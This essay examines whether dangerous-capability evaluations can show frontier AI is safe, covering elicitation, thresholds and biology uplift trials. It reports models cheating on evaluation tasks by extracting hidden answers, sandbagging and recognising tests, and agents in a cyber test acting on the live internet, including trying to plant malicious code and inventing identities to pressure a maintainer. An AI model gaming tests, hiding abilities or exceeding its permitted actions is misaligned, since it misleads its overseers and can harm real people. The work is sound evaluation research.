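# Do dangerous-capability evaluations show that frontier AI is safe?

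## What the tests measure and how they are used to argue for safety

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, or doing the research that produces more powerful AI. The companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, run these tests and report many of the results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards at release. Government institutes and nonprofits also run tests. One nonprofit, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), co-founded by Beth Barnes, tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release in 2023, under its earlier name, ARC Evals.

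Success on these tests is a warning sign, so a model that completes the tasks gives its developer a reason to add safeguards or withhold it. Developers can also cite a model's failure as a reason to call it safe to release, but that inference is harder to judge.

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) gave an early and influential account of the tests' purpose in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. The 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres. They distinguished what a model is able to do from what it is inclined to do, which they left to "alignment evaluations". A model that could write a working cyberattack but declines every request for one has the ability without the inclination. Their rule of thumb was that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous, whatever its inclinations, if its abilities would be enough for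 extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues goals nobody gave it. They defined extreme harm as being on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### From a threat to a test

AI researchers usually measure a model's general skills with a benchmark, which is mostly a fixed set of questions. In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, a July 2024 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Barnes explained how an evaluation differs. The evaluator starts from a threat model, a concrete account of how a model could lead to a particular harm, and works backwards to an experiment. Testers first practise on one set of tasks to fix failures that have nothing to do with ability. They then score the model on another set while watching for signs that the measurement has gone wrong. Much of this work is elicitation, the effort to get a model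 to show its full ability through prompts, tools, extra computing or further training.

In one of METR's threat scenarios, a model obtains computing power, runs copies of itself there, and nobody can easily shut it down. Evaluators then list the activities this would involve. Someone would have to rent servers to the model and accept payment, and the model would have to install itself and keep running when something breaks. Even at this stage, the list could be wrong, because it reflects how people imagine the job and a capable model might do it differently.

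Testers then have to turn the activities into a task they can run repeatedly. Barnes gives the example of paying criminal groups for servers while a government tries to prevent it, which no tester can let a model do. As a harmless substitute, testers might give the model a small budget and a mock hosting company, and ask it to get an ordinary program running on a rented machine. This version leaves out the criminals, the police and any need to hide.

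Barnes told Filan that the most faithful version of such a task might take several weeks and cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars in computing. The result of one long run also depends a lot on luck. So testers prefer many short tasks, such as installing a single component or repairing a single fault, but these leave out most of what makes a long project hard, like noticing in the second week that a choice made in the first was wrong. Testers can also turn the hard moments into quick questions, such as whether a proposed next step in a half-finished installation is the right one, but recognising a good step is easier than finding it unprompted.

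Barnes thought that simplifying the tests often makes models look more capable than they are. Questions that are easy to write and label tend to be the ones models master first, well before they can do the real task, and a professional exam predicts much less about a model's competence than about a person's. A simplified test can therefore raise a false alarm as well as miss a danger.

### Thresholds and warnings

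A score means little until someone has decided what score would matter. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. One possible threshold Barnes suggested was the ability to improve the efficiency of running AI systems by as much as a top machine-learning engineer could in a day.

The threshold has to be set some way below the dangerous level because abilities grow between tests, users find better ways to draw them out, and safeguards take time to build. Evaluators can define the dangerous level and set the threshold below it, or they can build the hardest test they are confident a model would pass before becoming dangerous, then make it harder as they learn more. Both methods need a scale on which scores rise steadily as models approach the dangerous level. In 2024 Barnes called the lack of such a scale the biggest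 bottleneck. Researchers could forecast how the error in predicting web text would fall as they trained larger models, but nobody knew how that error related to risk.

Because of the margin, a model can cross a threshold without being dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July 2026 was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

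Shevlane and colleagues had envisioned evaluation as a warning system of this kind. Developers would test smaller models before a large training run to try to forecast the results of the bigger one. They would test again at intervals during training, before release, and after release as users found new applications. Shevlane and colleagues wrote that a worrying result should be enough to delay a training run or pause one already under way, and they advised companies not to promise customers a release date. They called evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and listed what it would miss: threats nobody had thought of, abilities that appear only in larger models, and effects that depend on the world outside the model. They also feared that people would trust the evaluations too much and release risky models as a result.

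### The argument from failure

A warning system does its job when it goes off. Developers also draw conclusions from its silence, and that takes a different argument. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. When its main claim is that the model cannot cause the harm even if it or its user tries, it is an inability argument. Google DeepMind researchers built one in 2025 about whether a model could scheme against its developers. Spelled out, such an argument needs four premises:

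1. Causing the harm requires ability X.
2. If the model had X, the tests would reveal it.
3. The model failed the tests by a sufficient margin.
4. The finding holds for the period and the use in question.

If all four are true, the model cannot cause that harm in that setting. But any one of them can be false even if the others are true. A model might cause the harm by a route that does not need X, or it might get X from a person or another AI system. The tests might leave an elicitation gap, meaning that the model could do more with better elicitation than the tests showed. Shevlane and colleagues point out that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly improve its performance. A finding can also become outdated if a developer trains the model further or connects it to new tools.

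METR's tests of GPT-4 show how a margin can work in practice. The team had no access to fine-tuning, further training that might have brought out more ability, so it helped the model in other ways. GPT-4 was bad at using web pages, a weakness the testers expected engineers to fix soon, so a person acted as its browser and followed the model's instructions for where to click. The testers also corrected certain mistakes that they thought further training would remove. The model still failed at the next obstacle. Barnes accepted Filan's description of this result as a soft upper bound, meaning that the model could not do the frightening things even when the testers cheated a little on its behalf. She accepted it provided that nothing had gone badly wrong with the setup and that OpenAI had made a reasonable effort in its own training.

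Showing that a model can do a task takes much less evidence than showing that it can't. Once the model has completed the task, the remaining doubts are whether it had met something very similar before, got lucky, or had too much help. In a much-quoted episode from the same tests, GPT-4 got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA for it, but METR's staff had prompted it to consider the worker as a resource. Barnes was surprised by the fuss and said the team had only been messing around. The usual remedy for these doubts is to develop prompts on one set of tasks and score the model on another.

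A model can fail a test for many reasons other than inability. The testers may have used the wrong text format, or a website may have blocked the program as a bot. The model may have misread the instructions or declined to help. It may also be sandbagging, which means performing below its ability, whether strategically or not. A research engineer from Anthropic once scored zero on one of METR's tasks after spending all the available time on an ambitious idea that did not work. That score did not prove that the engineer lacked the skill, and testers likewise need to check for other explanations before using a model's zero to support a claim of inability.

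### What Barnes claimed for the tests

Barnes knew about these weaknesses but still thought, in 2024, that the case for safety depended mostly on capability tests. METR aimed to work on the most "load-bearing" evidence, which for the models of that time was these tests. The alternatives were less developed. Control evaluations test whether monitoring and other restrictions would stop a model that was trying to do harm, and alignment evaluations test whether it would try. Neither seemed essential for the models of 2024 because, even with no restrictions, and even if someone leaked them and put them to the worst possible use, "there's nothing they could do that would be that bad."

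She also argued that the other kinds of evidence depend on measuring capability well. We need to know how good a model is at evading a monitor to judge whether the monitor would catch it, and knowing how much the model understands about its training helps us judge whether its good behaviour in training is sincere. This part of the case seems more durable to me because it does not depend on models being weak.

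The second argument does not depend on models being weak, so it has aged better than the first.

The safety argument assumes that tests would reveal an ability if a model had it, but she told Filan, "We don't have good evidence of upper bounds." She did not rule out that some untried trick would make even GPT-4 far more capable. Her evidence against this was indirect: METR had forecast how quickly the public would get GPT-4 to do things the testers had thought impossible, and the results were at the low end of the forecast. GPT-4 improved more through OpenAI's continued training than through sudden discoveries. She would have been more reassured by a set of decisions plainly necessary for the dangerous task, such as when to abandon a failing strategy, that a model could not learn even when trained on examples. But she said that in most cases a model given enough examples did learn, and did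 about as well as people.

Barnes also said that the tests would stop providing much safety once a model could improve itself, or could spend far more than the testers did on drawing out its own abilities. Failing a test would then no longer show that the model couldn't go on to do the task later.

### How METR's position changed

Over the next two years METR moved away from basing the argument for safety on tests before release. In September 2024 it found that OpenAI's o1-preview did no better on METR's tasks than the best public model it had tested, but it could not confidently put an upper bound on o1-preview's abilities. That December the American and British government AI safety institutes published results for the finished o1 and told readers not to treat them as an indication of whether the system was safe or appropriate to release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

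On 17 January 2025 METR published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay whose subtitle called pre-deployment testing "not an adequate framework" for managing AI risk. METR mainly objected that a company uses its models internally before releasing them to the public, and that a rogue employee or a misaligned AI agent could do harm during that time. It recommended better monitoring, disclosure of how companies decide to build more capable models, and much stronger protection for whistleblowers. In its update on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 at the end of that month, METR also said that capability testing before release is not sufficient by itself.

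A month later, METR (2025) judged it unlikely that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 posed large risks, but said that this belief came mainly from a general understanding of what current models could and could not do. The evaluations were consistent with the conclusion but could not have established it alone.

METR kept testing individual models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026, while also developing assessments of whole companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) said that AI agents were by then doing significant engineering work inside such companies, unlike the harmless models in Barnes's 2024 argument. For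 risks from misalignment, it called periodic assessment of a company much more promising than assessment of one model at its release. In September, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* similarly argued for giving outside evaluators employee-level access, because tests through an external interface miss risks that depend on how a developer uses its models.

METR's October 2026 proposal has three parts. The first would examine a developer's internal incidents and whether training may be hiding evidence of worse misalignment. The second would analyse whether the company's AI agents could cause serious harm without being caught. The third would estimate how much automation is speeding up the growth of AI capabilities inside the company. The argument for safety would still depend on capability, most obviously in the second part, but no longer on capability alone.

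Under this proposal, METR offers better public evidence about loss of control, which falls well short of certifying that a model is safe. That evidence does not address the risk of a stranger using a released model to make a weapon. Access also does not guarantee that the public sees the evidence. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. The company explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety and wanted outsiders to examine the material instead. Three weeks later, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk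 should be transparent*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is ahead of the science because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

### Three questions for any result

Whether a test finds an ability the model has depends on how hard the testers tried, what access and tools they had, and whether they looked into the failures or only counted them. A score of 20% is a weak basis for arguing that a model lacks an ability if nobody knows why it failed the other 80%.

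To judge whether a test measures the danger, a reader should be able to see how its task relates to the harm and what the testers left out. This applies to alarming results too, since a model can do well on a simplified task and badly on the real one it represents.

Shevlane and colleagues worried that developers might train models to pass the evaluations, as Volkswagen had designed cars to pass emissions tests, and suggested that auditors keep some tests private. Companies set out in their own release rules what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. When a company cites a result as evidence of safety, it matters who checked the result, who acted on it, and whether a bad result ever delayed a release or changed its terms.

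## Did the test find everything the model can do?

Testers usually begin elicitation by removing accidental failures. They choose a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and feeds back the result of each action, and try it on a small set of development tasks. Barnes told Filan that if every task fails for the same fixable reason, testers learn nothing about what would stop the model next. After fixing such faults, they improve the prompts and tools on the development tasks, then score the model on separate ones. A prompt that helps across a wide range of work is fair because any user could attach it to every request, but a hint written for one task may give away part of the answer. Barnes said that, ideally, the scored tasks would differ from the development tasks about as much as the real job differs from the scored tasks.

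METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that staff run each scored task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. They then check whether the model cheated and whether it had a large enough budget of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. If scores are still rising when the budget runs out, a user who spends more on tokens could get more from the same model. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

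As a last step, evaluators fine-tune the model on examples of the task, if the developer allows it. This can reveal an ability that no prompt brought out, or stop the model from refusing.

Better tools alone can greatly raise a model's score. In 2024, a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2 tested whether models could exploit buffer overflows, a common memory error in software. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of them. About two months later, Google's Project Naptime gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when allowed several (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*). The model's ability had not changed, so the first score was too low by a factor of at least fourteen.

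That gap was found in an old model and may be a different size in newer ones. Barnett and Thiergart thought future models might depend less on elaborate scaffolds, since developers would train them to work as agents, but called this prediction very uncertain.

### What zero successes can show

Even perfect elicitation leaves the problem of chance. Suppose testers run a dangerous task 100 times, each run independent of the others, and the model never succeeds. If its true chance of success per run is *p*, the probability of 100 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^100. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

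(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If a model fails 100 times in a row, testers can rule out success rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. But at a rate of 3%, someone else with 100 tries has a 95% chance of at least one success. This matters most where trying again is easy and success is obvious, as is often the case in hacking. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 failures in a row. Six failures on a single task rule out only success rates above about 39%, which is a good reason to pool results from many tasks.

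The calculation accounts only for chance. If the prompt was poor, all 100 runs share the fault, and another thousand would only give a more precise estimate of how the model performs with that prompt. The calculation also doesn't help if the task was unrealistic.

### Two models that METR could not bound

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. The group times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve to show how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success on that curve. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can work unattended.

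In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way and ran into cheating. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task forbade. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same scaffold, and the estimate depended on what it did with those runs:

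| Treatment of the cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given; far beyond the tasks' reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* put the lowest figure roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest at nearly seven working weeks. None of the three ways of scoring the cheating runs is satisfactory. The standard method counts them as failures, which can score the model too low because it might have succeeded without cheating. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, and leaving them out removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. Some cheating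 may also go unnoticed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked its cheating monitor against examples that staff had found by hand, and still treats its counts as lower bounds.

METR considered none of the three figures robust, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. It did not believe that the model would enable fully automated AI research, or that the model met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. METR based these conclusions on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

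METR (2026) had a different problem that month with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper bound on the model's ability quickly. If a model fails nearly all of a very hard set, testers have some reason to place its ability below the level those tasks require. But Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set an upper bound without more hard tasks.

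METR thought that Mythos 5 probably could not dependably carry out frontier research projects lasting several weeks without human help. It based this partly on the model's mistakes. Mythos 5 occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. The results were also consistent with a model roughly on trend, and a little further information from Anthropic supported the same conclusion. METR said that a more confident assessment would require more time, evaluations and information from the developer.

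Both judgements seem reasonable, but both rely on the trend, which cannot rule out that a model has jumped ahead of it. METR would most need its tests to catch such a model. The shared benchmark scores and the observed mistakes are better evidence on this point because they concern the model in question.

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on the online forum LessWrong, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Difficulty for AI also rises unevenly with task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined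 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one much more easily than from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

By November, METR was trying to extend its scale to measure more capable models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. The update added open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimated would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report by *MIT Technology Review*. Models had to design new AI evaluations, but METR's staff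 found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. We can learn things from these failures that we can no longer learn from a nearly solved set of coding tasks, but people have to judge the work, which is slower than automatic scoring and more open to dispute.

### Sandbagging and test awareness

All of this assumes that the model is trying. A model can sandbag, or perform below its ability, without planning to. Barnes told Filan that in a weak sense this is almost the default: models give up early, ask questions of a user who isn't there, or do worse at a task that seems out of character for a helpful assistant. Strategic sandbagging would mean failing on purpose so that people trust the model and deploy it. In 2024 Barnes thought this implausible for the models of the day, because they would have had to scheme within the computation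 behind a single token, and do it far better than they could when reasoning at length in writing.

She also doubted that every hidden ability matters equally. A model that cannot reliably use an ability in a test may not be able to do so in the real world either. An unreliable ability still matters if a harm needs only one success, or if the model, after finding the ability once, can keep it available.

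A year later METR was checking directly for sandbagging, or strategic underperformance. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped the group judge sandbagging unlikely. The same review caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist meant to establish that the results were not misleading. Reviews like this depend on the quality of the written reasoning, though, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

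Models are also getting better at recognising tests. As cheema noted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic's own investigations found that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more aware of their situation than its other recent models. This is a serious problem for alignment evaluations, which try to find out how a model behaves when it thinks the consequences are real. It affects capability tests only indirectly. A hard programming task with a score attached is plainly a test, but recognising that lowers the score only if the model is also inclined to do badly. A model can also consider the possibility that it is being tested without changing how it behaves.

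cheema presses this last distinction. Anthropic had examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts it connected awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that, a reader cannot tell how much to discount the results.

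The worry for capability tests concerns future models. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deception in AI systems, warned that a model able both to deceive and to recognise a test might appear benign during evaluation and act differently once deployed. More capable models would also be better at hiding that they had recognised the test. METR took some reassurance from GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and OpenAI caught it and told METR. This suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR wrote that it might become more concerned if later models seemed much better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

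### Can failure ever set an upper bound?

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long pessimistic about controlling advanced AI, argue that the problem is one of principle. Completing a task shows that a model can do at least that much, but failing shows little, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the testers drew out the best the model can do. More training, better tools or a new way of interacting with the model might turn the failure into a success. Models can also learn from material they encounter while working, so one that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might pick up the missing skills during the task itself.

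Barnett and Thiergart allowed an exception for misuse, where testers do not need to find everything the model can do. They only need to be better at drawing out its abilities than any attacker would be. Testers can have advantages that attackers lack, such as permission to fine-tune the model or access to a version without safety training. Those advantages vanish if someone steals the model or the developer publishes its weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone can use to run and modify the model. Barnett and Thiergart also doubted that testers could match a hostile state. They saw no such exception for a misaligned model acting on its own, since it might be far better than its testers at using its own abilities.

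Apollo Research had earlier called for a "science of evals", meaning methods rigorous enough to justify confidence in the results. This view is more hopeful because it treats the weakness as a sign of an immature field, which research could fix. Barnett and Thiergart think better methods would help but would not establish an upper bound on a model's abilities as long as testers infer those abilities only from behaviour.

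Barnes's reply on fine-tuning partly answers them. In the interview with Filan, she distinguished training by reward from training on examples. Reward can strengthen only what a model tries, so it can't teach a task the model never attempts. With worked examples, testers train the model directly towards the right behaviour. To keep failing, the model would have to resist the training itself, which she thought very difficult and probably a much later problem. If a model still fails after good training on examples, that is decent evidence that it lacks the ability.

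The reply fails where there are no examples to train the model on. Barnes acknowledged that an ability may be so far beyond people that nobody can demonstrate it, or that the model may do a task in a way people don't know about. Barnett and Thiergart make the same point about undiscovered kinds of security flaw: "We can't train on examples we don't have." So both sides agree that fine-tuning might expose abilities that people can demonstrate, but that it can't be relied on to expose others.

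Her other reply was to add a safety margin by helping the model past an obstacle and seeing whether it failed at the next one, as METR did with GPT-4. This works only if there is a next obstacle and the tester knows how to get past the current one. By the time it tested Mythos 5, METR was running short of tasks hard enough to be obstacles. The margin is most convincing for models well below the dangerous level, and frontier models have been getting closer to that level.

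### Realistic tests and contained tests

Good elicitation means giving a model whatever a determined attacker would give it. In July 2026, AISI did this in a cyber test, and the agents acted against real people.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which staff compared two simulated computer networks by running seven models on them, 122 times in all. To measure the most the models could do, staff left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering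 it and found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

The agents were trying to solve the task and had not been told to deceive anyone. In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the instructions so that the task appeared to have no permitted solution, but some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. Agents in later runs also found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left online. The runs were therefore not independent, although the calculation for zero successes assumes that they were.

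AISI concluded that the behaviour was possible and sustained, but could not say how likely it was in other settings or when the agent understood that its actions were real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and advised evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

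OpenAI pointed out that the settings did not reflect ordinary deployment. This matters for estimating the risk from the public product, but it matters less for arguing that the model lacks a dangerous capability, because that argument needs tests with the safeguards off.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed their design, and could resume most of its work. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. That is hard to dispute, but it makes a failed test harder to interpret, because a contained model can use only what the testers let through, while an attacker can use the whole internet. If the model fails, the testers have to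 show that nothing they blocked would have let it succeed.

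## Does the test measure the danger in question?

Even when testers elicit everything a model can do, they are measuring its performance on a test task, which is only a proxy for the harm. In biology, researchers have measured how much AI helps people answer written questions, write plans and do laboratory work. The help appeared smaller the closer the task was to laboratory work.

### Questions, plans and laboratory work

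The Virology Capabilities Test, from the nonprofit SecureBio, consists of questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it selects all the true statements and no false ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), 36 virology experts averaged 22.1%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5%. The experts did not use the model, so the scores cannot show how much it would help a person. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) came closer to measuring this by giving the test to novices, some with AI models and some with only the internet.

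Anthropic's Frontier Red Team has argued that quizzes are not enough, and that developers should run trials with real people and compare the model with the internet, the easiest alternative. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, while another group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one such trial for Anthropic and none for the other six developers it covered.

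*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on harmless tasks that together stand in for producing a virus. The staff who assessed the work did not know who had used AI. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks.

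Uplift here is the average result with the model divided by the average without it. For Opus 4's planning trial that is 63 / 25 = 2.52. (Anthropic prints 2.53, probably from unrounded scores.)

| Test | Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Uplift | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions, novices | Average score | 27.7% | 5.1% | 5.4 | Across all the study's benchmarks, AI multiplied the odds of a right answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
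| Weapon-acquisition plan, groups of 8–10 | Average grade | 63% | 25% | 2.5 | ±13 points on each grade |
| Laboratory work, 153 novices | People who finished the core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.8 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |

These uplift figures are in different units. A grade of 63% does not mean a plan has a 63% chance of working, and all the participants' plans in Anthropic's trial had critical failures.

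Anthropic's threat analysis put the limit of acceptable risk at an uplift of 2.8, and significant additional risk at 5. Opus 4 was below the limit, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule the danger out. That was sensible because the groups were so small. Pairing the extremes of the two ranges gives an uplift anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3, though both extremes at once are unlikely. The threshold of 5 was also flawed, since no model could have reached it in this trial. The control group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4.

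### Why strong scores and weak laboratory results can both be true

The laboratory trial did not show that AI's help was small. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. But so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its 95% interval is consistent with AI having raised completion from 6.6% to about 17%, or having cut it to below 2%.

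Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. AI users were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and they estimated the uplift on a typical task at about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Even so, the trial showed nothing like the fivefold gain on virology questions. The expert who writes a benchmark question has already noticed the problem, described it in the right terms and listed the possible explanations, so a novice can paste it into an AI model. In the laboratory, the novice has to notice the problem, work out what to ask and recognise a bad answer. On one of the core tasks, the models often gave wrong answers, and participants using AI requested materials sooner than those without it but were no more likely to request the right ones.

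Some of the difficulty was also physical. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that they learned things from watching someone do the work that they did not learn from text. More practice using AI might also have helped, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. But heavier users of AI did no better than light users on the one task where enough people succeeded to compare them.

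The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. It began with models available in June 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. Newer models may make fewer of the errors that held people back, and people may have become better at using them. The trial also did not test trained biologists, teams or anyone with more than eight weeks. Participants also avoided some obstacles, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

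There are trials with newer models, including one on virology protocols in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. But a trial of protocols still measures what people can write, and in the earlier trials the results for written work did not match those for hands-on work.

### From "rule out" to "cannot rule out"

Anthropic describes most of its tests as "rule-out" evaluations. A low enough score shows that a model is below a threshold, but a higher score doesn't establish that the model has crossed it. That takes a "rule-in" evaluation, which is harder and usually needs a trial with people.

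When Anthropic released Opus 4, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model whose abilities were far enough below the thresholds. It could also release a more capable model if it added the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which include protections against theft of the model's weights and filters that block help with weapons.

Anthropic released every Claude model before Opus 4 with only its basic protections. Some of the early assessments were weak, and Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques (Anthropic, 2026). It still judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7, the last model before Opus 4, did not need ASL-3.

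Tests of Opus 4 gave mixed results. The model scored 0.83 on one long virology task, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set for ruling the ability in, and 0.72 on another, which was inconclusive. Deloitte's specialists noted substantially increased risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon. But Opus 4 beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern. The Virology Capabilities Test was no longer useful because even Sonnet 3.7 had scored above the expert average. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, saying it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 required them.

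In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on judgements more subjective than it would like.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, drops fixed safety levels as the basis of its recommendations. Anthropic now says it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends instead that developers make "a strong argument" for safety. For known biological weapons, the argument should show that neither using the product nor stealing the model will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For misaligned AI, the argument can at first rely heavily on what the model is unable to do. As the risk becomes harder to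 rule out, the argument has to draw on monitoring, restrictions and evidence about the model's inclinations.

Relying on an argument better reflects what the tests can establish, but it makes the policy harder to enforce, because there is no score a developer can fail to reach. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy's first version committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument, and would prefer third parties to decide.

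By June 2026 Anthropic was treating Claude Mythos 5 as able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 described a single model in two forms. Fable 5.1, for general use, has safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1 lacks those safeguards. Since the underlying model is the same, a capability test can't show why only Fable 5.1 is fit for general use.

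In July 2026, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in both biology and cybersecurity. It had never before given that rating to the smaller, cheaper models in a family. In biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The models exceeded OpenAI's marks on three of four relevant tests, but OpenAI thought two of those three might now be too easy to be informative. It called the biology rating precautionary and said laboratory trials might still change it.

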